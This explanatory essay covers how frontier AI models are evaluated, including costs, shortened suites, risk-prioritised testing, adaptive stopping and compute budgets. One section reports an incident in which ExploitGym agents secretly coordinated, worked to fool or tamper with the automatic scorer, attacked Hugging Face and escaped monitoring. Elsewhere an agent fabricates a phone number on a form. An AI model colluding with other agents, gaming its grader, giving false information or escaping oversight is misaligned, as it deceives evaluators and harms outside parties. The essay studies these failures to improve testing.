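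First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, avoids some of these problems by using new questions in each round. In October 2026, thirty experts met for two days to grade five systems' solutions to ten problems. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, and Astra alone solved seven for $36. The scaffold and OpenAI's model had each solved two fewer in the previous round. But that round had different problems, which may have been harder, and a change of two out of ten could easily be luck. Using new questions protects against leaks, but it removes the fixed scale that makes a suite useful for tracking progress.

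Published scores can become outdated even when the test is still useful. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of papers that evaluated language models and found that the typical paper tested a model about 10 points below the best one then available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly more than the 8 or so points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, so the larger figure may be partly due to estimated test dates for the other papers.

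### Saturated tests and consistency

A saturated test can still show that a model has lost an ability. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) compares this use to the small tests that programmers rerun after every change to their code. If a model drops 20 points on MMLU after its developer updates the training data, something has gone wrong, whatever the original score was.

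Such losses are easier to detect when scores are high, because high scores vary less by chance. With 1,000 questions, a fall from 98% to 96% is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance rarely produces it. A fall from 50% to 48% is only 0.9 times the standard error and could easily be noise. A developer who drops a suite as soon as models master it therefore gives up a good way to detect declines. How often to rerun the suite depends on how much the model has changed.

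Evaluators can also learn more from easy tasks by testing whether models answer them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to succeed across repeated tries and related variants, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%), and one weaker model scored 18.6%.

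Some drop is unavoidable when several answers must all be right. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only about 89% of the time (0.97^4). But the lower figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to automate a process, and a single-try score doesn't show it.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in visual perception. Fixed suites can evidently still find gaps in leading models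 if their designers look for tasks that models fail rather than tasks that people find hard.

### What the suites cost

Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, and each run adds to the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 account from the EvalEval Coalition, collects the costs of several suites. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, tests language models with questions in 42 scenarios. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs nine models on nine agent benchmarks. In MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions, and in PaperBench, it tries to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. The last column multiplies each cost by eight.

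| Suite | One evaluation | Single run | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | One model, through a paid interface | $85 to $10,926 | $680 to $87,408 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, 21,730 attempts in all | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| MLE-bench | One agent | $5,500 | $44,000 |
| PaperBench | One agent | $9,500 | $76,000 |

Running all of HELM on 30 models cost roughly $100,000. An attempt on the agent leaderboard costs $1.84 on average, while an attempt to reproduce one paper in PaperBench costs about $475. Most of that pays for the tested model's tokens, and another $66 pays for a second model to grade the work against a long list of criteria.

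Running a benchmark several times can show how reliably an agent handles different tasks, which a single run can't. On τ-bench, a test with customer-service tasks, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, the second figure would be under 2% (0.6^8). The agent must therefore succeed consistently on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

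Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On one web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171. Careless grading can waste the money altogether. In the original version of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

These prices are small for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million training a model, but large for universities, journalists and even government institutes. The Hugging Face article warns that developers may become the only ones able to produce reliable scores for their own models. It recommends that evaluators publish the full record of each attempt in a shared format, so that other groups don't have to pay to repeat the same runs.

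### Shortening a suite

The usual way to save money is to ask fewer questions, and item response theory, a method from educational testing, helps choose which ones to ask. It uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch AI's index, but for single questions instead of whole benchmarks, so each question gets its own difficulty and slope. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the question's information about the model's ability is slope² × p × (1 − p). With a slope of 1, that is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.02 for one it gets right 98% of the time, so one question of the first kind gives as much information as about 13 of the second.

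tinyBenchmarks used this theory to cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. Each of the 100 questions stands for a larger group on which models do similarly. A random 100 would be less accurate, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points for a model that scores 70%.

Flash-HELM saves money by giving every model a short test and only the leading models a longer one. For example, testing 30 models on 10,000 questions each requires 300,000 answers. Asking every model 100 questions, and then the best five another 1,000 each, requires only 8,000 and still gives a fairly precise order at the top. On HELM, researchers found that 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking.

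Agent suites can be shortened by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The best available method keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved, since those separate agents best. It can't remove many because agent suites have few tasks. A hundredfold cut would leave 140 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, but PaperBench has only 20 papers, so the same cut would leave a fifth of one. Each remaining task still needs a long, expensive attempt. Outcomes also vary between runs and scaffolds, so a suite may need repeating, and eight runs of one shortened by a factor of 3.5 cost more than twice as much as one run of the original. No general method exists for shortening suites in which each test involves training a new model from scratch.

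The successful methods preserve rankings and average scores, but even a short suite that ranks models correctly may be useless for finding rare abilities. If 14 of the 14,000 questions test a dangerous skill, a random selection of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Deliberate selection could easily do worse, because a question that every existing model fails adds nothing to a ranking. The method for agent suites removes all tasks that fewer than 30% of past attempts solved, which are the tasks where a new ability would probably show up first. Evaluators concerned about dangerous capabilities should keep such tasks, even if they add little to the ranking.

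Researchers also question how well item response theory suits AI. In education, thousands of pupils may answer the same questions, but there are far fewer AI models, and many from the same developer are closely related. Costa cites simulations in which small, clustered or unusually distributed samples of models made the estimates for individual questions and the rankings unstable. Costa thinks the theory can still work if enough well-chosen models and questions connect the scores.

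The difficulty ratings may also be wrong for new models, because they come from older models' answers. A model with a different mix of abilities may find the hard questions easy and the easy ones hard. Leading models already have uneven abilities, since they can solve research mathematics problems but miscount coffee mugs. An evaluator can check whether the ratings still hold by running the full suite once on a new model and comparing the result with that of the short version.

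### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which an agent works on one or a few long, real tasks and people closely study what it did. In their first such test, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code, sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The test cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

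The records showed behavior that a pass mark would have left out. For example, the agent made up a phone number for the review form. It also changed its approach to use fewer tokens, though nobody had asked it to.

The main argument for long tests of a single task is that benchmarks can miss what an agent can do under good conditions. An agent in an automated test may fail because a website requires proof that it is human or limits its requests. A person can remove these obstacles in one long test but not in hundreds of short ones. Evaluators can also allow a much larger token budget when they run only one task. A government that wants early warning of a new capability can learn a lot from one success, because what works once at great expense may soon be cheap and common, but a company that wants to know how often an agent will complete its customers' orders needs an average over many attempts.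 Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before making it public, and they advise app stores to prepare for large numbers of automated submissions.

A single run of an open-world test is weak evidence of an agent's reliability, because an agent that succeeds at a task only 5% of the time will still pass one trial in twenty. Evaluators also can't use single trials to rank agents, since the variation between runs may be larger than the difference between the agents. Repeating the trials is often too expensive. In one such test, an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, so a hundred repeats would cost about $2 million.

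Judging the result is also harder than grading a benchmark. When people help the agent, it is harder to tell how much the agent did itself. The records can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. The web also changes, so an agent that repeats the task a year later may find the solution online. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators document every intervention, release the records, and report success rates over many attempts where they can afford them.

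Those measures make a success easier to trust, but a single failed run still doesn't show that a model is safe to release.

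## Which tests should come first when not everything can be tested?

In risk-prioritised testing, evaluators start with a harm and work out which test would reveal the danger, rather than starting with existing tests. One well-built task may settle whether a model needs stronger safeguards, even when the answers to thousands of other test questions would have no effect on its release.

### From a threat to a decision

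As in the earlier power company example, the evaluator describes the threat, identifies the capability that limits the harm, builds a task that measures this capability, sets a threshold, and decides in advance what will happen if the model crosses it. OpenAI has done this for cyberattacks, and in August 2026 the process led it to pause work on GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released.

A threat model describes who could cause harm, by what means and how much. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide which models need safeguards. The framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. One of its threat models is an attacker who uses AI to break into military or industrial systems.

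The limiting capability is the step an attacker can't manage without the model. Many criminals can already write a convincing phishing email, so a model that writes a slightly better one adds little to this risk. Far fewer can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks. If a model could find zero-days cheaply, many more attackers could reach targets that are now too hard for them.

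To test whether a model can attack well-protected software on its own, evaluators need a task that requires it to do so. A quiz on security terms is not enough, and neither is an exercise built on a published flaw, because the model may have read about the flaw in training. The agent needs real software of this kind, the tools an attacker would have, and no human help. Good tasks are expensive because evaluators may have to buy unpublished flaws to build them.

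OpenAI sets two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

Each threshold is tied to a decision. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. If it reaches Critical, it needs them during development too, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

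On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused some of the work and ran more evaluations. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level, the first OpenAI model to reach it. OpenAI had acted on the possibility 25 days before it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. That is the right order if, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because a developer that waits for proof of danger will act too late whenever its tests are too weak.

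Developers can also rank tests by how likely each is to change a decision and how much damage that change would prevent. A test that would lead to the same decision whatever its result has no value for that decision. Suppose a cyberattack would cause $10 billion of damage, but the developer already plans to use its strongest safeguards, so another test has only a 1% chance of changing its plans. Suppose fraud would cause $1 billion of damage, and a test has a 30% chance of leading the developer to add a safeguard it would otherwise omit. If the change in plans prevents all the damage, the cyber test is worth $100 million (1% of $10 billion) and the fraud test $300 million (30% of $1 billion). If the two tests cost the same, the fraud test should come first, even though a cyberattack would cause ten times as much damage.

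Running a cheap test before an expensive one often saves money. OpenAI wants automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, plus occasional deeper studies that check whether the automated ones still work. Suppose a screening test costs $1,000, a deep study costs $100,000, and only models that fail the screening get the deep study. If four in five models pass, the average cost per model falls from $100,000 to $21,000. But a dangerous model that passes the screening never gets the deep study, so the screening threshold should be low enough to flag many harmless models too.

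### How developers choose their risk areas

Before evaluators can rank tests, someone has to decide which hazards to consider, and the main frameworks do this in different ways.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible way of leading to harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, new (people couldn't have done the same thing with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI met all five in the April 2025 version. OpenAI studies five other areas, which it calls Research Categories, but doesn't yet track them in the same way. They include the undermining of safeguards and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

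Requiring that a capability be measurable is understandable, because nobody can run a test that doesn't exist. But it means that even a grave hazard can stay off the main list because evaluators don't know how to test for it, so the list partly reflects which tests evaluators know how to run.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind looks for the lowest capability level at which a model could contribute to severe harm. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

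In Europe, developers can't choose freely what to test. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to look for risks and to assess four in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. To meet the Code and a Californian law, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, which covers these four. It applies mainly to released models, but in some cases also to internal models that might get around oversight. The company also tracks three areas under its own separate framework, and manipulation isn't one of them.

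Anthropic has moved away from fixed capability levels. The first version of its policy defined these levels and the protections each one required, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't provide those protections in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly, it said, to make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, which took effect in July, centres on written risk reports, with a procedure for outside review (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). A report can discuss a hazard that has no set threshold, but without a fixed threshold, the developer has more freedom to decide afterwards what a result means.

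The lists overlap a good deal, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers read each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria. Agreement among the developers also can't rule out that they all overlooked the same hazard.

### Dividing a budget among hazards

Once the hazards are on a list, the evaluator has to divide the trials among them. Survey statisticians have a rule for a similar problem. A pollster who wants a national average should interview more people in regions that are large, where opinions vary and where interviews are cheap. The rule is

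n ∝ W × S / √c

where n is the number of trials for a hazard, W is its weight, S is the spread of outcomes (their standard deviation) and c is the cost of one trial. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

The rule minimizes the variance of the estimated total risk for a given budget, where total risk is the sum of each hazard's weight times its rate of harmful outcomes. This variance is the sum of W² × S² / n over all hazards. One more trial for a hazard reduces its part of the variance by about W² × S² / n², so an extra dollar reduces it by about W² × S² / (n² × c). If the reduction per dollar were larger for one hazard than for another, the evaluator could lower the variance by moving a dollar to the first from the second. In the best division, the reduction per dollar is therefore the same for all hazards, and solving for n gives the rule.

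For pass/fail outcomes with probability p, the spread is √(p × (1 − p)). It is 0.5 when a model does the harmful thing half the time and about 0.1 when it does so 1% of the time. The table divides an invented budget of $13,500 among three hazards. A test for power grid attacks takes a long agent run, a test of whether a model can be persuaded to help with fraud takes a conversation, and a test for bad medical advice takes one question.

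| Hazard | W | S | c | W × S / √c | Trials | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a power grid | 10 | 0.1 | $100 | 0.10 | 100 (7%) | $10,000 (74%) |
| Help with fraud | 3 | 0.5 | $4 | 0.75 | 750 (56%) | $3,000 (22%) |
| Bad medical advice | 1 | 0.5 | $1 | 0.50 | 500 (37%) | $500 (4%) |

The grid attack, the most serious hazard, gets about 7% of the trials and 74% of the money. A test report should include both figures, because someone who saw only the first might think the evaluator had neglected the grid attack, and someone who saw only the second might think the evaluator had tested little else.

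The rule gives a noticeably more precise estimate than treating the hazards equally. With the same $13,500, running about 128 trials for each hazard would double the variance of the estimated total, and spending $4,500 on each would increase it by 80%.

The weights are the weakest part of the calculation, because they come from judgement. If experts gave the grid attack a weight of 3 instead of 10, its share of the money would fall to 46%, and at a weight of 100 it would rise to 97%. An evaluator should try several plausible sets of weights and see whether the plan changes much. Here it changes a lot, so time spent on the threat model may help more than another hundred trials.

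### Why rare disasters need a minimum

The rule has a more serious flaw when the harmful outcome is very rare. Suppose the model would carry out the grid attack in one trial in a million. The spread falls to 0.001, and the rule then assigns the attack only about four trials, or 3% of the $13,500, although the attack is just as grave.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the spread and has to estimate it from a small pilot. If the true rate of harmful outcomes is 1%, a pilot of 20 trials has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of finding none. The estimated spread would then be zero, and the evaluator would assign no further trials to the most serious hazard.

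The rule correctly gives the most precise estimate of an average, and an outcome that almost never happens, even a disastrous one, adds little uncertainty to that average. But someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether the disaster can happen at all.

A larger weight can compensate in principle. If the spread is a hundred times smaller, a weight a hundred times larger restores the original share. But to choose that weight, the evaluator must know how rare the disaster is, which is what the tests were supposed to measure.

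A simpler remedy is to set a minimum number of trials for each grave hazard and apply the rule only to the rest of the budget. The minimum should be based on the success rate that would change the decision. If a 10% rate would block the release, the minimum is 29 trials, as with the combined conditions earlier. At $100 each, these trials cost $2,900, or 21% of the budget. The other $10,600 pays for about 2,270 fraud trials and 1,510 medical ones. Much rarer behaviour would need a much larger minimum or a way to forecast its rate from fewer trials.

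### Stopping when the answer is clear

The allocation rule fixes the number of trials in advance, but an evaluator learns more about the spread as results come in. Adaptive methods use those results to decide what to run next.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has released optstop, a program that ends a test once its result is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that this is needed because some evaluations of leading models now take hundreds of millions of tokens, and faster releases leave less time to run them. Repeating every task ten times uses as many runs on a task that the model always passes as on one where the outcome is uncertain.

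The program described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) calculates a credible interval after each batch of trials. This is a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, 97% by default. The program stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. As a backup, it also stops when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Otherwise, the test runs to its full planned length. The program applies these rules both to single tasks and to groups of tasks, such as one model's attempts at one benchmark.

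Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass/fail, graded and continuous) with low, middling and high performance. Most settings had 200 tasks with ten attempts each. Pilditch ran all the trials, recorded where optstop would have stopped, and compared the shortened results with the full ones. Optstop would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, with an average of 81%. This would have changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

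At a hypothetical price of $10 per attempt, a plan of 2,000 attempts costs $20,000, and the average saving would free about $16,200 for testing hazards where the answer is still unclear. The saving may be smaller on long agent tasks. The experiment used question-answering and writing benchmarks, and models far behind today's best, such as GPT-4o. A plan with two attempts per task also leaves much less to cut than one with ten.

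Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, since a run of failures makes the interval narrow. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target effectively becomes a one-point target. In a simplified calculation that treats all trials alike and starts with no assumption about the success rate, 68 failures in a row would be enough to stop testing without this safeguard, compared with 348 with it.

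The safeguard helps, but it can't rule out a rare behaviour. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 71% chance of failing all 348 attempts. The main experiment never triggered the safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch tested it separately. For a grave hazard, an evaluator should keep a fixed minimum number of attempts and use optstop to save money elsewhere. AISI itself advises starting with completed evaluations, or letting optstop record its decisions without acting on them, until the savings have proved safe.

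### Letting a model propose the capabilities

Optstop needs existing tasks. Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE) also automates the choice of what to test. A strong language model divides a subject into capabilities and writes tasks for each one. In mathematics, it identified 433 capabilities and wrote 11,800 tasks, which covered 94% of the mathematical skills that Wikipedia lists.

Testing every capability would be expensive, so ACE places the capabilities on a map where those with similar descriptions lie close together. It tests a few, then estimates the scores of the others from their neighbours and how uncertain each estimate is. It then repeatedly tests the capability whose result should most reduce the uncertainty across the whole map, a method called active learning, until the estimates are good enough. For example, if the model does well on two kinds of integral, ACE should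 test a distant part of geometry before a third, nearby kind of integral. ACE tested fewer than half of the capabilities and came within 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the result of testing them all.

That part of the experiment used only 78 capabilities, all in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The generated tasks were fairly good, and people who reviewed 180 of them agreed with the automatic check on 165 (92%). Writing and checking realistic tasks for cyberattacks or laboratory work would be much harder.

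The savings also depend on similar capabilities having similar scores. As with predictions from a general score, the dangerous case is a skill at which the model is far better than at similar skills. ACE would estimate a low score for such a skill and might never test it.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by changing how the method chooses the next test. Suppose ACE estimates a 30% success rate on one dangerous skill, give or take 10 points, and 10% on another, give or take 20. A method designed to reduce uncertainty would test the second skill next, because its estimate is less certain. A method designed to find danger would test the first skill next, because its success rate could plausibly be as high as 40%, compared with 30% for the second. The ACE paper suggests choosing tests in this latter way to find a model's strengths, and this approach suits safety testing better than trying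 to learn equally about every skill.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* predicts a model's performance on untested tasks by comparing the tasks' demands with the model's abilities on the same scales, such as reasoning and domain knowledge. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study mathematically when results on some tasks can guarantee a model's performance on a whole family of them. They find that when a claim has to hold in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how much those environments differ. Someone who can't describe the environments in which people will use a model therefore has little basis for a guarantee.

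### Hazards that nobody listed

All these methods direct effort towards hazards or capabilities that a person or model has already identified. An unlisted hazard gets no trials, however well the evaluator divides the budget. Covering arrays have the same limitation because they combine only listed factors. Critics of risk-prioritised testing can therefore argue that it will leave evaluators most confident about familiar dangers and unaware of new ones.

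An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports them, at least in part. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

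The agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had tasks that were mistakenly impossible. They cooperated on ways to fool or tamper with the automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of this work. METR concludes that they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to produce information for the group, and together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

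METR's account is limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and lacked a small part of the records. They also didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. But the main facts about the communication and the attack don't depend on fine details of the records.

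ExploitGym measures whether an agent can exploit software. OpenAI could not have learned from even a perfect set of scores whether hundreds of agents would organise to defeat the scoring. Testing a few agents first probably wouldn't have revealed it either. One agent set up the main message board, and most of the others joined after coming across it. With 20 agents instead of tens of thousands, there might never have been a board. The hazard depended on how many agents ran at once, a condition few test plans would include.

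In its 2025 framework, however, OpenAI did warn that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. But it left long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in the Research Categories, partly because such areas were harder to measure. Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

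So the incident involved two failures. Nobody seems to have planned a test for large-scale cooperation between agents, as the critics would expect. OpenAI had, however, described the danger of a model escaping its controls and gave it too low a priority. A longer list would not have corrected that mistake, but a better estimate of the model's abilities might have, and so might a rule that every strong model be monitored until tests show that monitoring is unnecessary.

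### Reserving money for exploration

Evaluators can answer the critics by reserving part of the budget for exploratory testing, in which testers look for surprising behaviour without specifying it in advance. They might give agents a realistic computer environment and a vague goal, then read the records for anything odd. The July incident suggests some less obvious set-ups. Testers could include impossible tasks to see what agents do when honest work can't succeed. They could also run many agents in a shared environment and compare their behaviour with that of agents working alone.

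Models can do some of the exploring. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune have one model act as a scientist and invent open-ended tasks for another model, or for itself, to discover abilities and failures that nobody specified. This is cheaper than employing people to invent tasks, but the model inventing the tasks may overlook the same things as the model being tested, especially if both come from the same developer. Adding human testers and a model from another developer would make this less likely.

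A reserve is worth keeping because it gives a chance to find something the other tests can't reveal, while making their results only slightly less precise. The standard error of an estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the money spent, so taking 10% away from the listed hazards makes their combined estimate about 5% less precise (1/√0.9 = 1.054), and taking 20% makes it about 12% less precise. In the $13,500 example, a 10% reserve would be $1,350, enough for 13 long agent runs at $100 each.

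Evaluators won't learn much from thirteen runs, though, and thorough exploration can be expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI just to investigate the July incident. An evaluator that reserved 10% of its budget for exploration would need a total budget of $4 million to cover that amount. Smaller evaluators would do better to share records and findings than to explore alone.

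Exploration also has no natural end, because testers can't tell what share of the unknown hazards they have covered. Finding nothing may mean only that they looked in the wrong places, so exploration is a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe. A developer under time pressure may find it easy to cut, because no threshold depends on it. Such a cut would be harder to hide if the developer set and published the share of testing effort reserved for exploration before testing started.

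Open-ended tests need strong containment because the behaviour they are meant to reveal may be harmful. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test in which the company had no part. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies mainly on sandboxed environments for protection during research, then adds alignment tests and close monitoring when its staff begin to use a model.

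Monitoring can also catch hazards that no test was designed to find, because it covers the model's ordinary work as well as its evaluations. Constantin reports that the system OpenAI introduced after the incident checks every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, so a $10,000 evaluation would cost about $12,000. But its classifiers are also designed to detect kinds of activity that someone has judged concerning, so people still need to read a sample of the records that raised no alarm.

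When exploration finds a hazard, the evaluator can add it to the ranked list. For example, the idea that agents might cooperate to deceive a grader was a vague worry before July 2026. An evaluator can now write a threat model for it, vary the number of agents and the share of impossible tasks, and set how often the behavior must occur before the developer has to change its plans. The evaluator can then weigh funding for this hazard against funding for the others on the list, and spend the reserve on the next search.

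## How much compute must a model get before its failure counts?

A model can fail a well-chosen test only because it ran out of tokens. Evaluators cap the token budget to keep tests affordable. For years the cap rarely affected the result, because models lost track of long tasks well before they reached it. That began to change around November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that the newest models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual and solved some tasks no model had solved before.

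### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's success rate against its token budget. An evaluator can draw one by giving every attempt a large budget and noting how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, with up to 50 million tokens each. Four succeed, after 0.4, 3, 8 and 30 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The success rate at each budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then:

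| Token budget | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

An evaluator who had set the cap at 5 million tokens would have reported 40%. That figure is a lower bound, since a higher cap can only add successes. Even 80% is a lower bound, because the fifth attempt might have succeeded after 70 million tokens. The success rate is good evidence of a limit only once it stops rising as the cap increases, and only for the scaffold and prompts the evaluator used.

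One set of long attempts gives approximate results for all smaller budgets without further runs. They are approximate because an agent told it has 1 million tokens may plan differently from one told it has 50 million. The curve of success rate against budget also can't fall, because it counts the first success and ignores later changes, but a model that keeps working sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

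On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. In the power company example, a 10% success rate was enough for the experts to advise against release. If each doubling between AISI's two budgets adds the same number of percentage points, the model reaches 10% at about 3.8 million tokens, so doubling the 2-million-token budget would have turned the experts' advice against release.

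Extra time helps most when an agent can use it to check its work. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for another model and have to get the difficulty right. Raising the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes nearly tripled Kimi K3's score, from 0.184 to 0.541. An agent has to run the other model on a draft task, look at the pass rate and adjust, because it can't predict the difficulty by reasoning alone. The 45-minute limit left too little time for this.

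In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests why large budgets used to be wasted. If developers trained an early reasoning model with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, giving it a million in a test probably didn't help. Some newer models keep improving with far more compute than they used on nearly all their training tasks. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. If so, evaluators can no longer use a model's training budget to estimate where its performance will level off.

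### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

The broadest measurements come from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), which gives capability curves for seven benchmarks and 12 models in total. The researchers ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, they reused AISI's earlier cyber results. Ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text, and five had tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

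The budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but a second model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five in which it was told only that its answer had been saved.

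The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest token budget that evaluators usually allow and the study's cap. The last column shows the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens, calculated by dividing the total gain by log10(cap/usual budget).

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
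| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little because the study raised the budget by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, they rose more than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench scores barely changed even with 625 times as many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when a model can search, revise or test its work. On HealthBench, the model has no tools and no way to check its advice.

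The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only the 12 public problems, where a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems, and because the gains differed widely between models.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, seems to conflict with these figures. It reports gains of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks. For the two software benchmarks, the starting point explains most of the difference. The post starts from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range that evaluators usually allow, while the table starts from the top of that range, and most of the improvement comes between those two points.

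The blog's 22% is probably a relative increase, not a gain in points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 12 points over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, so they can't have risen 22 points over part of it. On FrontierMath, the average score rose 11.7 points to about 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%, which is close to the blog's figure. A reported gain from extra compute therefore means little without the starting budget and the unit.

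### Has the curve levelled off?

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is still rising at the cap with

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

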